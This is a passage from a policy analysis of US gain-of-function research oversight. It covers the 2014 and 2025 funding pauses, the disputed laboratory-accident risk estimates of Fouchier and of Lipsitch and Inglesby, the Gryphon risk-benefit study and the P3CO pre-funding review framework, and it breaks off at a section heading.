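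The government's power to stop current work depended on how it had funded that work. Agencies ordered contractors to stop, but they could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, and they made the same request to researchers without federal money. The distinction may have meant little to the people affected. Some called the letters they got from NIH "cease-and-desist" letters, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

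Even this fairly narrow definition covered some work that few people feared. Several groups were adapting the MERS virus to make mice sick because they needed an animal for testing vaccines and drugs. Mice are mammals, so the pause applied, even though the scientists expected the changes to make the virus more harmful only to mice.

The 2025 definition was much wider. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work "could result in significant societal consequences" and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes. These included greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a change in which species the agent can infect, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. The president did not define "significant societal consequences". Scientists who study drug resistance or how microbes evade the immune system often do work that resembles something on the list, so whether they had to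 stop depended on how officials judged the consequences.

NIH officials disagreed about who should make that judgment. The director's office asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most pathogen research, for projects that could meet the definition. NIAID staff drew up a list and removed projects they considered harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH said in a statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had acted "inappropriately" by deciding for themselves which projects were dangerous.

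In July 2025, *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* were the first to report what followed. Drawing on their reports, Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and advocacy organization that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, put the number of suspended awards at more than 40. By its own count, at least 22 concerned tuberculosis. It also cited a letter from Memoli to the White House, obtained by *Science*, that listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. The *Washington Post* reported that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had judged safe.

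Treatment Action Group opposed the 2025 suspensions and NIH defended them, but both say that NIH's leadership paused some projects its own specialists had cleared. A broad hold can be sensible for a few weeks, while someone sorts the harmless projects from the dangerous ones. In 2014, NIH also began by pausing projects that only might qualify. Unlike in 2025, it then asked the scientists about their experiments and soon began releasing some of them.

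### Who could grant exemptions

In 2014 the head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security." Scientists applied to the official who managed their grant or contract. Agency staff first considered whether the pause covered the experiment and then whether the work was urgent enough. If they thought it might be, they passed the request to the agency head.

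The first exemptions came about two months after the pause began. At a National Academy of Sciences meeting in December 2014, coronavirus researchers defended their mouse experiments and persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert and prominent critic of the H5N1 studies. He said it seemed "reasonable and prudent" to end the moratorium on coronavirus work, since nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in people. The next day, Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland and other scientists learned that they could resume their work, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). NIH confirmed that it had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to an updated version of the same NPR story from KRCU (2014).

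The number of exempted projects later rose to ten, nearly half of the 21. Francis Collins, still NIH director, gave the *New York Times* the figure of ten when the pause ended, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

This could mean that the exemption process worked or that the original definition was too broad. For the MERS projects, both seem true. Inglesby argued that the experiments were not very dangerous to people, but the formal test was whether they were urgent. MERS researchers could meet it because the disease was killing people and doctors needed treatments. An equally low-risk project with no urgent purpose might have had to wait.

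Fouchier received stop-work orders in October. Instead of applying for an exemption, he asked the government to define the worrying experiments more precisely so that he could continue the rest of his work. He was right to ask, because a project can contain many experiments, only one of which is dangerous.

The process was weak by GAO's standard of independence, because NIH decided on exemptions for research it was funding. The 2025 order improved on this in principle by requiring agency heads to report any exception to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would review it with the president's national security adviser and other agencies.

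NIH scientists and grantees never got to use this safeguard. On June 18, NIH announced in a second notice with the same main title, *Implementation Update* (2025), that it would accept no requests for exceptions for work that met the definition. It also gave grantees 12 days to search their own research for projects that NIH had missed. They had to report any they found, but the notice gave them no procedure for arguing that NIH had suspended a project by mistake.

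### What had to happen before work could resume

Officials tied the end of each halt to the adoption of a new policy. They had good reason, because lifting the halt earlier would have returned the research to rules they considered inadequate. But it meant that the scientists bore the burden of any delay, while the officials writing the policy controlled how long it took.

The 2014 plan set out a nine-month process. In the first six months, the NSABB would study the risks and benefits, and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, would hold public meetings where scientists could respond. Officials would then have three months to write and approve a policy.

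The NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. The government took another 19 months to turn them into working rules. The White House issued general guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted the P3CO framework on December 19 of that year. NIH lifted the pause the same day in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

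The health department had to review the remaining projects under the new framework before they could restart. According to GAO, two influenza projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 went through this review in 2018 and were approved to continue. Both have since finished. The approvals show that the pause was not simply a slow way of canceling research, though they do not prove that the original concerns were mistaken.

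In 2025 the president set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, which fell in early September. The White House published the policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. Meanwhile, NIH had made the suspension harder to end. The executive order required the suspension to last at least until officials completed the policy, but NIH's June 2025 notice changed the condition to the policy's implementation.

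In July 2026, NIH said it would lift the suspension and begin processing the flagged projects only after two steps to implement the new policy were complete. Agencies had 120 days to publish their own guidance, and the government had 90 days to set up the independent review body. Both deadlines had passed by the end of November. Even after the suspension ends, some of the scientists may not get their funding back, because the policy permanently bars federal money for work that the reviewers find to be DGOF.

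### Did the halts buy time for better decisions?

The best argument for a pause comes from the H5N1 dispute, in which the NSABB saw the work too late to have good options. If officials stop the work first, they can decide what to allow before another laboratory presents them with a finished result.

The 2014 pause produced substantial work. The NSABB commissioned a risk and benefit study of about 1,000 pages and a separate ethics paper, and the National Academies held two symposia, as CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* recounts. The resulting framework had eight criteria for funding decisions, and its definition of the research it covered improved on the one used during the pause. It dropped the list of three viruses and focused on ePPPs, so a virus that scientists had made more dangerous only to mice would be much less likely to be covered.

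Marc Lipsitch, then a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading advocate of tighter control, called the framework "a small step forward." He thought officials had defined the most worrying research appropriately after a long debate. But he doubted the criterion requiring scientists to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. A scientist could always satisfy it, he said, by choosing a question so specific that only the dangerous experiment could answer it.

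In December 2014 Fouchier said that a numerical comparison of risks and benefits would be close to impossible and that the answer would "still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere." The study could still inform that judgment, since people can make better judgments when they have examined the evidence. But his prediction raises the question of why the experiments had to stop for more than three years when the analysis was largely complete after 19 months.

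Officials also did not use the extra time to try out the new framework. Inglesby said he would have liked to see whether it worked as intended before the government ended the pause. NIH could have tested whether reviewers applied the eight criteria consistently by sending a few paused projects through the new review while keeping the others on hold.

It is harder to argue that the 2025 halt gave officials time for analysis. The president asked them to write a policy with more independent oversight, audits and enforcement, and they eventually did. But he did not call for a new risk study, advice from the NSABB or public meetings. The 2024 policy, which replaced the old rules, was also ready to take effect the next day. If the administration thought that policy was too weak, it could have applied it meanwhile and added a short list of forbidden experiments.

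In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, welcomed some of the proposed protections but warned that the order threatened research that helps the country prepare for pandemics.

It is hard to say whether either halt made anyone safer while it lasted. Serious laboratory accidents are rare, and each halt affected a few dozen projects at most, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the halts helped. The policies that officials wrote and the research that scientists could not do are easier to measure.

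### Harmless work and the people who do it

The clearest harm from the 2014 pause was the interruption of the MERS mouse studies. Within a week, Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIAID, complained that the halt had disrupted efforts to find a small animal in which to study the disease. NIH exempted the work about two months later, but some flu researchers waited much longer.

During the pause, Kawaoka's group studied bird flu in a system that used no live virus. When the pause ended, he said his team would propose follow-up experiments it had been unable to do. His case gives some support to both sides, because the pause pushed a leading laboratory toward a safer method and the group still learned something, but Kawaoka did not regard that method as a complete substitute.

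Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues had spent a lot of time justifying their research while their projects were on hold, and that they did not know whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field.

The harm from the 2025 pause probably fell more heavily on work that posed little pandemic risk. Tuberculosis is the world's deadliest infectious disease, with 1.3 million deaths in the latest annual count cited by Treatment Action Group. Most of the suspended studies that the group examined used common methods to learn how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Some were intended to weaken the bacterium. NIH had flagged twelve of the studies under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment and evasion of detection.

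That category has some basis, since a laboratory strain of tuberculosis that no drug could treat would be dangerous to anyone who caught it. But NIH already had a check for this risk. According to GAO, institutions that take NIH money need the NIH director's approval before they deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy group with a strong interest in tuberculosis funding, added that all the suspended awards had passed peer review and complied with the existing rules on biological hazards. One might discount the group's tone because of that interest, but its description of the disease is hard to dispute.

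*Science* came to a similar view of the suspensions in August 2026, in a report that appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research have caused controversy"). NIH told *Science* that the 40 projects it had suspended in 2025 would remain on hold. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without working directly with pathogens. NIH had since suspended at least several more projects.

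The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organizations to protest the suspensions, which it said hampered the development of treatments and diagnostic tests and left the country more vulnerable to disease. The signatories included biosafety and biosecurity groups as well as scientific ones, so the objection did not come only from people seeking to restore their grants.

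Critics also claim that halts drive scientists out of the field. This is plausible, especially for young researchers whose jobs depend on a single grant, but there is much less evidence for it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that the July 2026 policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. She worried that its vague wording, much of which came from the executive order, would deter even low-risk work. Treatment Action Group warned of lost jobs at institutions in ten states. These are informed predictions, and testing them would require counting how many affected scientists changed subject, left research or moved abroad, and comparing them with similar scientists whose grants continued.

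### Features of a usable pause

The 2014 pause was easier for scientists to work under because they could usually find out what it covered and ask for a decision. The government named three viruses, described the effects it feared and published examples of work that could continue. NIH then discussed individual experiments with the scientists who ran them. In 2025 a scientist could have a project suspended because it might meet a vague definition, even if NIH's experts thought it did not.

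Exemptions were just as important. The 2014 pause exempted only urgent work, so harmless projects that were not urgent could not qualify. A better rule would also exempt any project that reviewers found to pose little danger. The White House review of exceptions in the 2025 order is worth keeping because it checks the agency that funds the research, but it can help only if the agency considers requests for exceptions.

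Officials also need to plan how laboratories will stop. In May 2025 NIH sensibly told grantees to identify "safe actions to halt" their research, since infected animals and live cultures still need care after funding ends. A sudden order to stop could create risks if nobody remains to contain or destroy the material.

Neither administration found a good way to end a pause. Both missed their own deadlines by a wide margin and faced no consequences. A pause could instead expire on a fixed date unless a senior official publicly renewed it and explained why. It might lapse before adequate rules were ready, but officials could reduce that risk by setting up a temporary review panel at the start. The panel would clear harmless projects first and keep only the dangerous ones on hold until permanent rules took effect.

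## Weighing risk against benefit: the estimates and the dispute over them

While the 2014 pause held up some experiments, scientists argued in print over how dangerous those experiments were. The two best-known estimates of the chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million. Both sides used the same accident records and multiplied the same kinds of probabilities, so a reader can trace the disagreement to particular assumptions.

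### Calculating the risk of an accident

To put a number on the danger of a project, a reviewer first estimates the chance that somebody in the laboratory catches the virus during a year of work. The reviewer multiplies this by the chance that the infection starts an outbreak that health officials cannot contain, and then by the number of people a pandemic would kill. The result is the expected number of deaths per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year):

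expected deaths = chance of infection × chance of uncontrolled spread × deaths in a pandemic

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation derived a 0.2% yearly chance of infection from CDC records and assumed a 10% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic. He further assumed that the pandemic would infect a fifth of the world's 7 billion people and kill a tenth of those infected, or 140 million. Multiplying the two probabilities by the 140 million deaths gives 28,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

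That figure is an average that no actual year would match. With these inputs, one laboratory-year in 5,000 would bring a catastrophic pandemic, and the rest would pass without one.

The average changes greatly when one input changes. Fouchier put the chance of an infection in his own laboratory at less than one in a million per year. Using one in a million with Klotz's other two inputs lowers the average from 28,000 deaths a year to 14. The table also gives the results using Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices, and using Fouchier's figure for the chance of spread. Every row assumes 140 million deaths in a pandemic.

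| Inputs | Chance of infection per year | Chance of uncontrolled spread | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz's rate from CDC records | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 | 28,000 |
| Klotz's guess for a rigorous laboratory | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 2,800 |
| Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 14 |
| Fouchier's infection rate and chance of spread | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0014 |

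Klotz thought even 14 was far too many, because no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that might kill 14 people a year. He also wanted reviewers to consider all the laboratories in the field together. If each of *n* laboratories has a yearly chance *p* of an infection that reaches the community, the chance of at least one such infection in *y* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*ny*). For 30 laboratories over ten years, that chance is 45% at the CDC rate and 0.03% at Fouchier's. Fouchier answered that only a handful of laboratories did this kind of work.

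Risks with the same expected deaths can also differ in ways that matter to the public. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, compared a 0.1% chance of killing 999 people with a 99.9% chance of killing one. The expected toll is the same, but few people would regard the two risks as equivalent, and a government might well treat them differently.

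### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

Critics of the research published the first of the two rival estimates in December 2014. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) wanted to show that a rough calculation was possible. They supported the pause until people with no stake in the outcome could do a fuller one.

The estimate began with reports from US laboratories registered to handle select agents. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate for level 3 was probably higher, because the laboratory-years also included laboratories at other levels, which the public records did not separate.

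Based on published models, they assumed a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world. By their estimate, each laboratory therefore had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. They assumed that 1% to 60% of infected people would die, taking the top figure from recorded human cases of H5N1. From these figures, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

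The paper appears to contain a slip in the middle of this calculation. It puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but its inputs (24% of 7 billion people, 1% of whom die) give about 17 million. The final minimum of 2,000 is consistent with 17 million.

NIAID's own level 3 laboratories reported three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 full-time workers per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have roughly a 10% chance of an infection each year, about 50 times the figure from the select agent reports. Using the NIAID data, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

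They listed reasons why their numbers might be too high. Most of this work took place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. But the numbers might also be too low, because they covered only American laboratories and counted only deaths.

### Fouchier's reply

When Lipsitch presented the estimates at a National Academies symposium that month, Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense," according to Rozell. Fouchier published his own estimates in January 2015.

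Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) argued that national averages were a poor guide to the risk at his laboratory in Rotterdam. His staff worked with the virus inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and were vaccinated against the strain they were studying. Because none of the infections in the select agent reports involved a virus, he started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years, then lowered it to account for each precaution. With ten people allowed into the facility, he expected an infection less than once in a million years.

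He then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He argued that a vaccinated worker taking antiviral drugs would shed less virus, and that quarantine would keep that worker away from nearly everyone else. He calculated that a laboratory infection would spread to another person far less often than once every 33 billion years. He called the risk "negligible," since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

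Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded laboratory infections, while natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. He thought the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the extra risk from a laboratory is worth taking.

### The assumptions behind the gap

Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier reached his figure by making seven adjustments to the same starting data. The table shows how much each adjustment lowers the estimate and lists the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

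| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, and counts by worker | 14 | Zero recorded cases cannot establish so low a rate |
| Extra containment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The records already include prompt treatment |
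| Infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and staff may miss the infection |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Nobody can know this before the experiment |

The adjustments multiply to give the 40 million. Reduced shedding and quarantine together contribute a factor of 10,000, and Fouchier had no direct measurements from laboratory accidents for either.

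The objection about zero cases is that the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the rate could have been as high as about 0.15% a year, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to correct. Many of those laboratories did not work with viruses, so the real upper limit is higher.

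Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection. Rozell cites a study's estimate that an escape has a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected. If staff missed only 5% of infections, quarantine could reduce the overall risk by at most a factor of 20, even if it worked perfectly in the other cases.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought Fouchier had considered the wrong kind of accident. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff had sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. This moved the material away from the airtight cabinets, vaccines and trained workers meant to protect against it. Fouchier replied to Klotz that it was unclear how these incidents would change his estimate, since nobody had become infected.

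Fouchier had a point that a reviewer who relied on averages and ignored his laboratory's precautions would overstate its risk. Even Klotz allowed a factor of ten for rigorous safety practices, though he called it a "guestimate." But Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger case about the final risk estimate. In April 2015, Fouchier conceded in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* that his own factor of ten needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses in such studies, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

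Possible errors in the model are another reason to distrust a figure like 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite Ord and colleagues, who warn that when a model gives a very small probability, the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's model is wrong and that the true risk is 0.01% a year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, that possibility alone makes the risk one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure.

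### The Gryphon assessment

In March 2015, NIH awarded Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract for an independent study, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm had eight months to assess the benefits of research on modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses, and the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse.

Gryphon used the same basic formula as the earlier estimates but modeled each part in more detail. NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) includes the firm's account of its method. Analysts first mapped the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could release a virus. They then simulated whether the first infected people would infect others and whether health officials could contain the outbreak. A third set of models estimated illness and death if the outbreak spread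 worldwide. Where the published record had gaps, the analysts interviewed laboratory workers, safety staff and public health practitioners. They ran the models with a range of values for uncertain inputs.

Gryphon built its assessment around comparisons. It asked how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than the natural virus it came from, and how much more the research would achieve than other ways of studying the same problem. This avoided some of the trouble that Fouchier and his critics had run into, because the unknown rate of worker error cancels out of the comparison if workers make mistakes equally often with both viruses.

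In Gryphon's models, only a small minority of accidents, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Most alterations that raised the risk still left it below that of the worst natural pandemic strain. The main exception was a virus that combined the transmissibility of a pandemic strain with a high death rate. Gryphon also concluded that deliberate misuse deserved as much consideration as accidents.

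Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, acknowledged its gaps to the National Academies in February 2016. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that most accidents in biology laboratories begin with human error, but his team had found almost no data on how often people there make errors, apart from figures on animal bites. The team had to borrow error rates from other industries, which Casagrande said prevented a rigorous estimate of absolute risk.

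*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) nevertheless quotes an absolute figure from Gryphon's report, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the NIH pause. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from the select agent reports, the combined chance would be about 0.15% to 1.5% a year. Gryphon's range is lower than that but vastly higher than Fouchier's calculation implies. However, the range is weak support for either side, given what Casagrande said about the missing data.

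The study also had no agreed limit on acceptable risk to compare its results against. In one of Casagrande's examples, a change to a seasonal flu virus made an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape local control and about ten times as deadly worldwide. A reviewer can multiply these to get a 20- to 30-fold increase in risk. But that increase might be acceptable if the original risk was low, or if a laboratory down the hall is working with a more dangerous natural virus. Casagrande thought that much of the gain-of-function dispute came from different views of how much risk was acceptable.

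Gryphon had tried to use a historical pandemic strain, which it treated as a reasonable maximum, as a reference point for altered viruses. Between January and February 2016, it changed its view of which historical strain was riskiest after accounting for immunity people had gained from more recent flu viruses. Casagrande acknowledged that any comparison with a particular strain was arbitrary. He proposed that officials instead set the highest tolerable risk for each level of containment and apply it to both natural and altered viruses.

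Klotz (2015), an outside critic, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to study a thousand pages before the NSABB discussed them, so he confined himself to the chapter on accidents. Months earlier, Rozell had doubted that any such study would settle the dispute, but he thought it might at least get people to argue in the same units, since some estimates gave risk per laboratory and others risk per worker. He warned that putting a number on a subjective quantity "only engenders suspicion" when data are sparse.

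### How the NSABB used the study

The NSABB had helped design the assessment. In May 2015 it approved a framework that guided NIH's oversight of Gryphon, and a working group followed the firm's progress until the results arrived in November. When the full board discussed the results in January 2016, its panel included both Inglesby and Fouchier. This was a better arrangement than the one at the 2012 meeting, which Osterholm had criticized for relying on experts who did the same kind of research.

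In *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the NSABB used Gryphon's study to distinguish experiments that raised serious concerns from those that did not. The report recommended extra federal review for gain-of-function research of concern, a category defined by high transmissibility and high virulence. Those two traits had also stood out together in Gryphon's models.

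This was a sensible use of the evidence, because the comparative results were the strongest part of the study. The board left reviewers to judge whether the benefits of each project justified its risks, without setting a maximum acceptable risk or a formula for weighing deaths against knowledge. The health department later built the P3CO criteria on that approach.

### What the research has produced

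Estimates of benefit are harder to check than estimates of risk. Critics and supporters do not even agree on what counts as a benefit.

Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that reviewers should compare a risky project with whatever else the same money could buy, such as other flu research, vaccines or better surveillance. Basic research can have unforeseen benefits, as supporters often say, but so can the safer research that loses the money. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani drew a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. On their reading, an experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods could not provide. *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis, notes that the Code was written for research on human subjects, so applying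 it here requires an argument that the same principle covers people outside the laboratory.

For its January 2026 report, ten years after Gryphon's study, GAO searched the scientific literature from 2019 to 2024 for results. It found 11 relevant sources, added some policy reports, and interviewed eight experts.

Seven of the eight experts said gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. Five sources cited the two H5N1 papers of 2012 as examples. According to one report, scientists could not have gained some of this knowledge any other way.

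The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One who believed it had helped said that scientists used it to test whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One who disagreed said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous laboratory strain will ever appear in nature. The literature was divided too. A 2023 article in the journal *mBio* argued that earlier work on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not led directly to any FDA-approved product.

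Some of this disagreement is about what "led to" means. Supporters count a study if it added to the knowledge that vaccine developers later used, while critics count it only if developers used it directly. Almost any competent study of a virus could meet the supporters' standard, but much valuable basic science would fail the critics' standard. GAO's broad definition of the research also makes it easier to find examples of benefit, because it includes work that few people consider dangerous.

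The four-to-four split is also not a poll of scientists, because GAO chose four of the experts for having written articles that its search found and the others partly for their range of views. Seven of its 11 literature sources were commentaries and only two were research articles. After more than a decade of argument, there was apparently little systematic research on what these experiments had achieved.

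GAO found no accident or outbreak that had definitively resulted from the research. Seven of the eight experts agreed, while the other blamed the research for COVID-19, whose origin remains unresolved. Seven experts still said the research can pose safety and security risks, while one thought people overstated those risks.

Doubt about whether findings in ferrets apply to people can weaken both sides' arguments, because it can reduce both the risk and the benefit of the research. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets might spread poorly in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered what would follow if only one in four such viruses was dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, and they thought even that was far too high. But health officials who used the experiments to decide which natural viruses to worry about would be wrong at least three times out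 of four. CDC scientists had reported sending teams to Cambodia partly because of findings from this research. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether the viruses there were more dangerous than others, so nobody could tell whether the decision had been a good one.

### What a review can decide

One way to compare risks and benefits is to express both in lives. Flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, and the 2009 pandemic killed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people through respiratory illness. A pandemic of that size every 30 years would kill about 3,000 to 7,000 people a year on average. A project with an expected toll of 28,000 deaths a year would do more harm than good even if it prevented all of these pandemic deaths, while one with an expected toll of 14 would need to prevent fewer than one in 200 of them to break even. Both projects would look better if the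 natural pandemic were much deadlier.

Reviewers cannot use this calculation to decide a real case, because nobody can say what share of pandemic deaths a given experiment would prevent. Rozell notes that this share depends partly on health systems outside the scientist's control. A year into the 2009 pandemic, there was enough vaccine for only a quarter of the world's population. The result would also depend on an infection rate that nobody has measured well.

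Reviewers can still compare two ways of answering the same scientific question. They do not need an exact accident rate to prefer a method that uses a harmless strain over one that uses a dangerous strain. Rozell calls this inherent safety, the idea from chemical and nuclear engineering of removing a hazard instead of adding protections around it. A CDC review of the 2014 anthrax accident concluded that staff could have used a strain that does not cause disease. Even Kawaoka agreed at the National Academies symposium that some gain-of-function work could use safer techniques.

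Reviewers can also use relative risk to decide on precautions. If an alteration makes a virus 20 times as dangerous, the laboratory should have stronger protection than it needs for the original. Casagrande thought his study could support such decisions, but not a judgment that the benefits were worth the risk.

Cases are hard when the question seems important and no safer method will answer it. Someone then has to decide how much risk the public should bear and who should suffer the consequences of uncertainty. Lipsitch and Inglesby would not let a laboratory claim a large safety factor without data. Fouchier objected that many of the arguments against his research applied equally to natural pathogens, which scientists study without the same restrictions. Casagrande's proposal for a common limit would answer that objection. A reviewer could then ask applicants for evidence for each safety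 claim and count only the supported claims when judging whether the project met the limit.

Better accident records would make this more practical. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish incidents by biosafety level, so that analysts could divide the number of infections by the right number of laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande called for research on laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). GAO has long recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but as of December 2025 the government had not acted.

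## Review before funding: the P3CO framework and the problem of referral

In December 2017 the health department turned the NSABB's advice into a procedure. Before NIH or another agency in the department could fund research likely to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP), a group of officials from across the department had to review the proposal. But the group saw only the proposals that a funding agency sent it, and in nearly five years it received three.

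The P3CO framework takes its design and its name, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight," from *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued in 2017. The guidance did not bind agencies and provided no extra money. But an agency that adopted the kind of review it recommended could lift its part of the 2014 funding pause, so the health department had a good reason to follow it.

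### How a proposal moved through the review

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out its procedure in *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017). Peer reviewers first judged whether a proposal was scientifically sound. If it was, and the funding agency was considering funding it, agency staff had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). If they thought so, they had to refer the proposal to HHS.

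NIAID, the NIH institute that funds most pathogen research, made this decision in two stages. A program officer looked for proposals that the framework might cover, and then an institute committee decided which ones to refer. According to GAO, the committee also identified other options for the scientists, who could change or remove the experiments that would need the department's review, or submit a new proposal.

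The framework did not cover natural pathogens. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine work, even if the scientists made a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent in the process. HHS and the White House could also agree, after consulting four other departments, that a particular pathogen no longer needed the special review.

For each referral, the department convened a group under its Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which handles public health emergencies. The members were supposed to cover ten fields, including biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics and public health policy. They considered an analysis of the project's risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks, and they judged the proposal by eight criteria, condensed here:

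- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No feasible method could answer the same question equally well with less risk.
- The scientists and their institution can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
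- The scientists will communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding lets officials manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion, which oddly seems to require that the pathogen be dangerous, was presumably meant to test relevance. Scientists have less reason to create a pathogen that is unlikely ever to cause a pandemic outside the laboratory.

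A proposal that failed any one of the eight criteria was supposed to get a negative recommendation, but most of the criteria left a lot to the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers could check an institution's safety record, and HHS officials told GAO that they did, but the framework did not specify how large a benefit would justify a given risk.

The group could recommend funding the project, rejecting it, or funding it only if the scientists changed certain experiments or took extra precautions. It could also suggest that the scientists check whether existing vaccines and treatments would work against the new pathogen, or plan how to publish their results.

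The funding agency then made the final decision and reported it to HHS and OSTP. The group's advice was not binding. HHS officials told GAO that while OSTP was drafting its guidance, the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency had the legal authority to award money and attach conditions to it. GAO examined the two projects that NIAID had funded after a review and found that the grant conditions, which included extra reporting requirements, matched the group's recommendations. The funding agency was also responsible for making sure the scientists met the conditions.

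### The four projects that HHS reviewed

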